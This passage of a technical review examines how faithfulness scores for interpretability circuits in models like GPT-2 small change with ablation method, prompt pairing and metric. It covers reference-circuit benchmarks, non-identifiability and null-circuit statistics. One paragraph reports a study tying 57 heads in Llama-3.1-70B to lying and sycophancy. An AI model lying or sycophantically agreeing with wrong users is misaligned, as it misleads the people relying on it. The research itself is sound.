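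### Docstrings and sports players

The other two circuits show that a setting's effect can differ between circuits. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak published the docstring circuit in 2023. Their four-layer model is given a Python function followed by a half-written description of its parameters, and must predict the next parameter. They measured the share of prompts on which the right parameter had the highest logit. When they ablated nodes by substituting activations from corrupted prompts, the circuit scored 58%, compared with 56% for the full model.

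Miller and colleagues tested Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring circuit and found that edge ablation gave a much higher score with mean activations than with activations from corrupted prompts. They suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted the circuit less if they had ablated edges with corrupted activations, and more if they had used means. When the test followed the token positions in the circuit's description, the score fell sharply for both nodes and edges, whereas on the IOI task it had risen. Miller and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out.

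In the sports-players task, Pythia-2.8B reads a line such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" and has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with means, it scored roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from corrupted prompts, which always named a player of a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because those activations steer the model towards a specific wrong answer.

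The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls a player's sport, not everything the task needs, so a score of 0% doesn't necessarily make the circuit a failure. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact destroyed performance under both replacement values, which supports their more limited claim.

### Worst cases instead of averages

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the inputs on which a circuit departs furthest from its model. They tested the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits by replacing the edges outside each circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. For each task they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs.

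Earlier work used closely matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in an IOI pair had the same place and object, and only the names differed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any clean prompt to be paired with any corrupted one, on the grounds that the published explanation of the IOI circuit gives no role to the place or the object. They also repeated the test on a million matched pairs.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
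|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the worst mixed IOI pair, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives someone a basketball. GPT-2 small confidently predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction is "them". The divergence is 14.64, so the circuit gives "Tiffany" a probability of roughly one in a million or less. With matched pairs, the average divergence is much lower, but the worst is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The worst matched examples are ordinary sentences in which the circuit usually repeats the giver's name.

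The IOI circuit seemed to do particularly badly with romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Kisses and necklaces appear in six of the ten worst mixed pairs, but one sentence about a kiss accounts for four of those, and the other four pairs all involve a basketball. In the matched test, eight of the ten worst pairs feature a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the dataset's eight objects.

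On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted prompt. That prompt contains a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to output "file" even though the clean prompt never mentions it. As in the sports task, the replacement values themselves favor a particular answer. The Greater-Than circuit was the most robust. Its worst mixed pairs combine a late clean year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which permits almost any completion. Even on these pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten cases.

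Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a bound to judge how many samples such a test needs. They use a slightly higher percentile of the sampled divergences, such as the 99.5th, as an upper limit on the true 99th percentile. This limit is too low only if too many samples fall below the true 99th percentile, and a binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For 95% confidence, 1,049 independent samples are enough. The million mixed pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts, but even if they count as only 1,000 samples, the confidence is 93%. The bound does not apply to the maximum, which can only rise with further sampling.

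Changing only which corrupted prompts were paired with the original prompts reduced the IOI circuit's mean divergence almost ninefold and the Greater-Than circuit's about 26-fold. The choice of corrupted prompts can therefore greatly change the measured divergence even when the circuit, ablation and metric stay the same.

### Corruption methods and metrics in single-component tests

The same sensitivity affects the search for important components, which happens before there is a circuit to score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses denoising to compare two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

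Using noise, Meng and colleagues found that the MLP blocks in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL matter most for recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped tokens. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak, so they do not conclude that noise always exaggerates peaks.

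The IOI experiments corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either by swapping the token or by adding noise. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. When the metric was the probability of the correct name, swapping tokens detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two negative name movers. Adding noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. When the metric was logit difference, swapping tokens detected both negative name movers.

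Measuring probability failed to reveal one negative head because probability cannot fall below zero. After the swap, the right name's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a fall of 0.027, and the missed head caused a fall of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head could be detected. Measuring logit difference, which has no lower limit, still revealed both.

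Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a token swap, but only 49% after noise. Noise also made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and using logit difference, with KL divergence as a reasonable alternative.

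The results also depended on which token was corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name failed to reveal most of the name movers, but nearly every technique found all three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of each name.

### A replacement value chosen by optimisation

There may be a principled way to choose between zeros, averages and other prompts' activations when they give different scores. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by asking how well the model could have done on the task without a component's information. An ablation can hurt the model by deleting that information or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing the activation from a football player's prompt with one from a basketball player's prompt deletes the evidence for football and adds evidence for basketball.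 They argue that only the effect of deletion measures the component's importance.

Their proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant *a*\* that does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average over prompts *x* of L(M(*x*, *a*), M(*x*))

Here M(*x*) is the full model's output, M(*x*, *a*) is the output with the component fixed at *a*, and L is a loss such as KL divergence. A constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so using one removes as much information as zero ablation does. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants that might be drawn, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve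 it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson measured single heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, 18% as much as using activations from an unrelated IOI prompt, and 89% as much as using activations from a corrupted prompt built to match the clean one. They attribute most of the damage from the harsher methods to spoofing. Matched corrupted prompts come close to optimal ablation for single components because they share most of their tokens with the clean prompt. The gap is wider for circuits of 1,000 edges, where the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best one under matched corrupted prompts.

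The choice of ablation method also changes how hand-built circuits score. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the published IOI circuit. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% lower loss than the published one. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, their method, because researchers built the published circuit from a thorough study of the model. That reasoning assumes the hand-built circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

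Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can give a high score to a circuit that lacks some of the components the model normally uses for the task. The replacement constants depend on the set of prompts, so they can stand in for components that provide the same information on every prompt, such as that a name comes next. The best constants also depend on which components are ablated, so rival circuits will usually be tested with different replacement values.

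*Causal scrubbing*, a test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues described in 2022, is much stricter. It requires that replacing an irrelevant component's output with any value it might normally take leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have few connections, reports that this requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation in early experiments, but defends mean ablation as an acceptable compromise. Causal scrubbing and optimal ablation define irrelevance differently. If a model can do without a component's information but is harmed when the component sends the wrong signal, the component passes as irrelevant under optimal ablation and fails under causal scrubbing.

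### Which disagreements are errors?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. In tiny compiled models, whose algorithms they knew, even the correct set of edges depended on the ablation. Mueller and colleagues accept this and, in MIB, fix the corrupted prompt for each clean one so that every method is tested on the same task. In their example, the corrupted version of an IOI prompt replaces one name with a random name, so the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than simply producing the right name.

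Many of the disagreements arise because different settings answer different questions about the circuit. Zero ablation requires the circuit to compute that a name comes next, whereas mean ablation over similar prompts can supply that information. Corrupting the second mention of a name traces the signal that the name has already occurred, while corrupting the first mentions traces which names they were. Node ablation tests whether a set of heads is enough, and edge ablation tests whether those heads are enough with only the listed connections. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising shows which activations are necessary for a behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. Two different scores can therefore both be correct, provided that the researcher says which question each one answers.

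When two settings give different scores, it helps to ask whether anyone would have wanted each answer before seeing the scores. Otherwise, any discrepancy could be defended by saying that the settings answer different questions. Nobody wants to know how a circuit performs when the rest of the model receives an average over exactly seven prompts per template. Those prompts are a sample from the ABC distribution, and a larger sample estimates the same average more accurately. If the score changes with the sample size, the smaller sample was inadequate, and the remedy is to add prompts until the score stops changing.

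The gap between ABBA and BABA prompts also needs a different explanation. Wang and colleagues proposed one circuit for both orders, so a systematic difference between them is evidence about how well that circuit fits. The same goes for the spread across individual prompts and for the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found with matched pairs, where the ablation stayed the same and only the sentence changed. An average can hide these failures, but they remain whichever question the measurement is meant to answer.

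The difference between results from mean ablation and from corrupted-prompt activations is harder to classify. On the IOI task, both methods remove the names but keep the information that a name comes next, so they test nearly the same thing. Much of the difference between their results may come from misleading information in the particular replacement values. If Li and Janson are right that this effect, which they call spoofing, dominates, that part of the difference is a measurement flaw. On the sports task, though, a researcher might want to know whether the circuit can override active evidence for a different sport, in which case the 0% is informative.

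### Later checks on newer models

The re-measurements above date from 2023 and 2024, and most are on GPT-2 small. Several papers from 2026 include smaller checks on newer models, often in an appendix, and most of these checks also find that results are sensitive to the measurement settings.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. It tests its circuits by replacing activations outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. With mean activations as the replacement instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive to this change when the test removed a comparable share of their edges. The circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that a test becomes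 more sensitive to the replacement value as it replaces more of the model.

Changing the ablation method can also make a finding disappear. In the Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits performed slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when ablated activations were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, but in none when they were replaced with mean activations. It also vanished under zero ablation, but accuracy in the models with at least 410 million parameters had fallen to 2% or less, leaving little to compare. (Scoring by source instead of by edge also changed the accuracy greatly.) The mean-ablation result has a similar weakness in those larger models, where the core shared by all the circuits scored close to zero.

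*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. It also found that, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a control set of heads scored higher than the circuit on several languages when all other heads were set to zero. But removing the control heads did much less damage than removing the circuit, so a high score for the remaining heads did not show that the model relied on them.

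The largest model in these checks is Llama-3.1-70B. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) proposes that one set of 57 heads contributes both to lying and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Replacing the heads' outputs with means (mean ablation) changed sycophantic agreement by 3.5 percentage points, an effect indistinguishable from that of replacing random heads. This result alone gives no reason to believe that these heads matter, but its confidence interval, from −10 to +17 points, does not rule out a moderate effect. The paper bases its claim about this model on two other interventions, projection ablation (which removes one direction from an activation) and path patching.

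As a counterexample, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report that their conclusions held when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. They studied six tasks on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their main conclusion about circuits of heads and MLP blocks is that removing one task's circuit damages that task about as much as removing another task's circuit does. Because this conclusion compares two scores, it can still hold when a change of ablation method shifts both together. Li and Subramani also remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact, so they replace far fewer components than a test that keeps only a small circuit. If sensitivity to the ablation method grows with the share of the model replaced, as the results in *Circuit Condensation* suggest, this may also help explain why their conclusions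 held.

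## Tests on models where the right circuit is known

Rescoring a published circuit under new settings shows that its score can change, but not which score to trust. To determine that, researchers need a model whose mechanism they know independently of any score, so they can check whether the higher-scoring circuit is better. Nobody knows GPT-2 small's mechanism in this way, so these tests mostly use small models built to compute in a specified way.

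### A program compiled into a transformer

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The model needs no training, so the program fully describes what it does. Miller and colleagues studied two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues had already used. One reverses a sequence, and the other, X-Proportion, outputs at each position in a string the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

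X-Proportion has two layers, but it uses only the MLP block of the first and the attention head of the second. The MLP block marks which letters are "x", and the head averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each letter's position in the string, which is the only information it uses from the edge that runs directly from the input.

Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation method. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from the third position in another prompt. This activation contains the same positional information, so the model still gives the right answer and the edge is dispensable. Zero ablation removes that information, which makes the edge necessary.

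Conmy and colleagues included the edge in the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but their discovery methods used or approximated resample ablation. They tested ACDC, subnetwork probing (SP) and head importance scoring (HISP). SP learns which nodes to switch off, removing as many as possible while keeping the KL divergence low. HISP estimates each node's importance from gradients. None of the three fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit, because resample ablating the edge changed nothing. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit by resample ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

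Miller and colleagues also changed SP and HISP to score edges instead of nodes. The earlier versions kept every edge between two important nodes, even useless ones, so some of the improvement in SP and HISP may come from this change. ACDC already worked with edges, so the new definition alone explains its improvement.

Even when the program is known, researchers still have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues warn that judging a discovery method by its overlap with a "ground truth" circuit can mislead if the two come from different ablations. Perfect recovery in such a tiny model is also weak evidence of how the methods perform on a trained model such as GPT-2 small.

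### Fourteen reference circuits and a measure of behaviour

In October 2026, Chuqin Geng and colleagues published a much larger test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They asked how often a faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits with the same number of edges above the better one.

Each of the fourteen tasks has a reference circuit. Ten tasks come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers designed to carry out specified computations. The other four use published circuits in ordinary trained models: the IOI circuit (963 edges in the version tested), the Greater-Than circuit (235 edges), the docstring circuit (24 edges) and a circuit of eight heads that GPT-2 small uses to predict the letters of an acronym.

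InterpBench specifies its circuits by nodes, so Geng and colleagues converted them by keeping every outgoing connection of each node. In the largest case, a circuit with 30 listed edges became one with 587. The converted circuits reproduce the outputs of the originals almost exactly, but they describe the mechanism much more coarsely than the listed edges do.

Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores, using separate sets of 100 prompts:

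- Faithfulness, *F*, is the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, with a minus sign so that higher is better. They calculated it under resample, mean and zero ablation.
- Behaviour, *Q*, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, always under resample ablation. For Greater-Than, *Q* is instead the share of completions with a valid later year.

A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher *Q* has the lower *F*. For example, if one circuit agrees with the model on 99% of answers and a second on 90%, but the second has a lower KL divergence, the score ranks the wrong circuit higher.

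*Q* measures answer agreement when everything outside the circuit is ablated, so it does not directly show which mechanism the model uses. If *F* uses zero ablation and *Q* uses resample ablation, they test the circuit under different conditions, so some disagreement is expected. The fairest comparison uses resample ablation for both. Even then, KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, while *Q* covers only the chosen answer.

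### Replacing part of a known circuit

Geng and colleagues first edited the reference circuits directly, without using discovery methods. They removed some of each circuit's edges (or heads, for the acronym task) and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. They replaced a single component or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each size where possible. They then compared all the edited circuits for a task in pairs.

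The table gives misranked pairs as a share of all pairs, calculated from the counts in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. The columns headed "5+ points" count only pairs in which the preferred circuit's *Q* was at least five percentage points lower.

| Ablation used for *F* | Trained models: all | Trained models: 5+ points | InterpBench: all | InterpBench: 5+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
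| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that differ in *Q*. With resample ablation, the score misranks far fewer and rarely makes a serious mistake. With zero ablation, it makes a serious mistake on more than a fifth of pairs, and on Greater-Than it misranks 53.4% of them, no better than chance.

Comparing the edited circuits with the unedited reference is a more direct test, because in InterpBench the reference is the computation the designers specified. Under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 50 of these 1,769 comparisons, all by less than five points. Under zero ablation, it misranked 539, including 364 by at least five points.

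The most extreme failure came from InterpBench task 93. The reference circuit has a *Q* of 99.89%, while the 30 circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced have an average *Q* of 10.78%. Yet under zero ablation, all 30 had a better KL score than the reference. KL divergence penalises a confident wrong answer much more heavily than an uncertain one, so the cause may be that zero ablation makes the reference circuit confidently wrong while the badly damaged circuits spread their probability more evenly.

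Switching to the logit difference helps on that task but hurts on others. In comparisons between the reference and the edited circuits under zero ablation, the number of misranked pairs out of 180 was:

| Task | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench 93 | 129 | 13 |
| IOI | 7 | 142 |

Here a higher logit difference always counts as better, even if it exceeds the model's own. The metrics can also all rank the worse circuit higher. When Geng and colleagues added the probability difference as a third metric, this happened in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons across the four trained-model tasks and the three ablations.

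*Q* can also be insensitive to large changes in a circuit. On InterpBench task 111, replacing three quarters of the reference circuit's edges lowered average *Q* only from 97.33% to 90.19%, so a circuit with mostly wrong edges could score nearly as well as the known one on that task.

### Circuits returned by discovery methods

Random edits create many poor circuits, whereas a researcher usually has to choose between fairly good ones. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that learns which edges to keep. They ran each method with 30 random seeds per task and 100 prompts per seed, which produced 1,680 circuits. Every method received the same prompts, and every circuit was the same size as the task's reference. After removing duplicates, they compared circuits from the same method and task.

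The table shows the percentage of pairs that KL divergence misranked:

| Method | Trained: resample | Trained: mean | Trained: zero | InterpBench: resample | InterpBench: mean | InterpBench: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 51.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 38.9 |

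Misranking rates under resample ablation are higher for the trained models than for the randomly edited circuits, but most misranked pairs differ very little in *Q*. Of 5,316 pairs, 959 were misranked, and only 36 of those differed by five points or more. The median difference was 0.67 points. On the IOI task, where each of the 100 test prompts is run with three replacement prompts, that is two answers in 300. With such small gaps, another set of test prompts could easily reverse which circuit counts as better. In InterpBench, the median was 0.11 points, and just two of 1,310 misranked pairs differed by at least five.

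The headline range of 13.2–24.4% in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* therefore comes mostly from choices between nearly equal circuits. It shows that small differences in KL divergence are a poor reason to prefer one discovered circuit to another, but not that choosing by KL divergence usually leads to a much worse circuit. Larger losses occurred under zero ablation, where misranked Edge-SP circuits in the trained models lost 11.75 points on average.

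EAP-IG's rates in InterpBench are low because its circuits had an average *Q* of 100% on seven of the ten tasks, which leaves almost no differences to misrank. On all ten tasks, its average *Q* matched or exceeded that of the reference circuit. If a discovered circuit agrees with the model more often than the known mechanism does, *Q* cannot show whether the method found that mechanism.

### Restoring signals from the full model

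Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's own components receive, so a circuit may score well because it is robust to the replacement values, not because it works the way the model does.

To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs of discovered circuits. The circuits in each pair had to differ by at least half a point in *Q* and still be misranked by KL divergence on the held-out prompts. For some of the connections outside the circuits, they replaced the ablated values with the model's own activations on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, looking for one that made the circuit with the higher original *Q* rank better on KL divergence. A selection counted only if it also worked on the held-out prompts.

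They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Each group contains the excluded inputs to one node, and the typical successful selection at that level was a single group of 17 connections. The worse circuit's better score therefore often depended on a small part of the ablation.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the cause of the error. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not try the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If 50 attempts could reverse most correct rankings too, the 96 successes would show mainly that close rankings are easy to change. They also point out that the restored activations may contain information the circuits would not have computed themselves. They use restoration as a diagnostic and do not propose it as a new faithfulness score.

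### Several circuits with the same answers

A better score would not solve the problem if several circuits in a model met the same criteria, because the criteria could not determine which one was right. Researchers call this non-identifiability.

A small network makes it easy to see. Suppose it receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four hidden neurons:

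- *n*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *n*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
- *n*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- *n*₄ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The network's logit is *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ − 2*n*₄ − 0.5, and it outputs 1 if the logit is positive. The four neurons have 16 subsets, so we can test every one with zero ablation. Six of them, including the full network, give the correct output for all four possible inputs.

The two smallest subsets have no neurons in common. The subset {*n*₁, *n*₂} checks whether either input is larger than the other. The subset {*n*₃, *n*₄} counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count when both are. These algorithms are different but produce the same logits on all four inputs, as the table shows. The last two rows of the table use inputs outside the task.

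| *a*, *b* | Full network | {*n*₁, *n*₂} | {*n*₃, *n*₄} | {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₄} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 10 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing logits instead of answers separates {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₄} from the two smaller circuits, but leaves those two tied. If we require the logits to match the full network's exactly, only the full network passes, so we have not simplified anything. New inputs break the tie, but different inputs favor different circuits. At (0.5, 0.5), {*n*₃, *n*₄} gives the network's answer and {*n*₁, *n*₂} does not, while at (0, 10) the reverse is true.

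Either pair still gives the right answers when the other is removed from the network, so the two pairs act like the inputs of an OR gate.

The same ambiguity appears in networks that learn XOR from data. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each is small enough to check every subcircuit, and several reproduce its answers on all four inputs. Many of these subcircuits are not contained in one another, and some have the same number of edges but different connections. Subcircuits that give the same answers can still produce different logits.

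Testing such networks on more inputs does not reliably show which subcircuit is right. When the training data included random noise, the two leading subcircuits remained practically tied on noisy inputs and on extreme ones such as (0, 10). With almost no noise in training, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme ones. Training with so little noise had left the network's behaviour largely unconstrained outside the four standard inputs, so its behaviour on other inputs was poor evidence of which subcircuit was right.

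Researchers also directly edited a neuron shared by the full network and a subcircuit, then compared how the two outputs responded. This put one of the tied subcircuits slightly ahead. But setting neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values changed the full network's output in ways that neither subcircuit predicted.

Larger networks may have more of these alternative circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks trained on Boolean tasks, wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit.

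Counting equivalent circuits can exaggerate the problem, though. If we added a fifth neuron that always output zero to the XOR network, every passing subset would also pass with that neuron included, and the count would double from six to twelve. The network would still have only two basic ways of computing the answer. Counting the smallest passing circuits, or grouping circuits by the algorithm they implement, would be more informative.

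### Reference circuits in trained language models

GPT-2 small has too many subsets of edges to test them all, so its acceptable circuits can't be counted exactly, as they can in tiny networks. But there is reason to expect several for the IOI task, because the model's backup heads create the same kind of redundancy as the two pairs of neurons in the XOR example. On that task, 30 runs of EAP-IG in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* produced 30 different circuits with an average *Q* of 98.07%, close to the published circuit's 99.00%. These circuits could still be very similar, since two circuits of 963 edges count as different even if they share 962.

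The results on misranking carry over only in part. Under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits in the trained models and 8.7% in InterpBench. The tasks, candidate circuits and number of ties also differ, so Geng and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the kind of model. In both groups, though, KL divergence disagreed with *Q* least often under resample ablation and most often under zero ablation. Since *Q* uses resample ablation, this pattern alone does not show that resampling comes closest to the true mechanism.

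Published circuits in trained models are also not ground truth in the way a compiled program is. Researchers inferred them from experiments with particular ablations, prompts and metrics, and these same choices make scores unstable. Geng and colleagues therefore use the published circuits as starting points for edits and to set the circuit size, and they use *Q* to judge whether a reference or its rival is better.

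The docstring circuit shows why this caution is necessary. Under resample ablation of its edges, it agreed with the model on only 34.00% of answers, compared with averages of 37.19% for Edge-SP circuits and 35.99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. It had slightly outscored the full model in Heimersheim and Janiak's more lenient node-level test. A discovery method that reproduced their 24 edges exactly would get a perfect score for overlap with the reference, even though its circuit would disagree with the model on about two thirds of prompts.

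The IOI circuit, with a *Q* of 99.00%, is a stronger reference. However, Geng and colleagues tested it only on prompts with the names in ABBA order, and *Q* measures only whether the circuit's answer matches the model's. The circuit can therefore reach 99% even though the share of the logit difference it recovers varies greatly from prompt to prompt, as Miller and colleagues found.

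## Comparison with null circuits and the choice of baseline

Researchers rarely know the right circuit in advance, but they can always build one that should score poorly, such as a random circuit of the same size. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.80 and random circuits of its size score 0.05, its edges probably matter to the behaviour. If the random circuits score 0.75, the 0.80 is almost no evidence of that.

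Each kind of null circuit tests a different alternative explanation for a good score, such as that any 1,000 edges would have done as well. A null is stronger when the explanation it rules out was more plausible to begin with.

### The empty circuit and the complement

The weakest null is the empty circuit, whose score is the floor in normalised faithfulness. A circuit that does no better recovers nothing beyond what the ablation left in place. On the sports-players task with mean ablation, a circuit has to get more than about 33% of answers right to beat this floor. But a circuit can do that with almost any useful information about the prompt, so beating the floor is poor evidence that the researcher has found the right components.

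The complement is a harder test. If the model still performs the task without the circuit, it doesn't depend on the circuit. This happens in the XOR network, where either pair of neurons alone gives the right answers.

A complement that fails is less informative. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. Some of the discovery methods they compared found much more faithful circuits than others, but the complements scored about equally badly for all of them. Removing a poor circuit therefore damaged the model's performance about as much as removing a good one, so the damage is informative only when compared with the damage from removing other edges.

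Li and Subramani found that removing other tasks' circuits did about as much damage as removing the task's own circuit. Another task's circuit is usually a harder null to beat than a random set of components, because it is more likely to contain parts that the model needs for many purposes.

### Random circuits of equal size

The most common null is a random set of edges of the same size as the circuit. Seth and colleagues use two statistics for this comparison in *CircuitKIT*. The improvement ratio is the circuit's score divided by the null's. The z-score measures the difference in standard deviations:

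z = (circuit's score − mean of the random scores) / standard deviation of the random scores

Suppose the circuit scores 0.80, and random circuits average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The improvement ratio is 5.3, and z = (0.80 − 0.15) / 0.05 = 13.

The ratio and the z-score can both be misleading. The ratio grows without limit as the null's score approaches zero. If the random circuits averaged 0.01, the ratio would be 80, even though the circuit would be no better. The z-score depends on how much the random circuits vary. If they averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a circuit scoring only 0.20 would have a z-score of 25. Reporting the raw scores alongside the z-score keeps readers from mistaking a large z-score for a large difference in scores.

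A z-score of 13 can also make a result seem more certain than it is. If the random scores followed a normal distribution, the probability of one this high would be about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, but 100 draws are too few to show whether the distribution is normal that far from its mean. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, we can conclude only that at most one random circuit in 170 would score this high.

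A rank test avoids the assumption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in the field, recommends this formula:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as good as the real one) / (number of null results + 1)

Here p is the p-value, the probability of ranking this high if the real circuit were another draw from the null. A circuit that beats all 100 random circuits has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is the lowest possible with 100 draws. Twenty draws are enough to get below 0.05, but testing many circuits requires more. A researcher who tests 20 circuits and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less for each. That takes at least 399 draws per circuit.

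Even a very small p-value shows only that the circuit is unlike a random draw. Discovery methods choose edges for their effect on the output, so we would expect the resulting circuits to do better than chance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for instance, all 75 circuits beat each of 100 random edge sets.

Random edges are unlikely to form the routes that the model uses. If a random circuit keeps 3% of the edges, its chance of containing every edge in a given three-edge path is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. The random circuit therefore breaks nearly all of these routes, and another circuit can beat it with only a few of the right edges.

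### Matching more of the circuit's properties

A null circuit is stronger when it shares more properties with the circuit under test. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) build random circuits from complete paths between the input and the output. If the real circuit outscores these, its score can't be due merely to its edges being connected.

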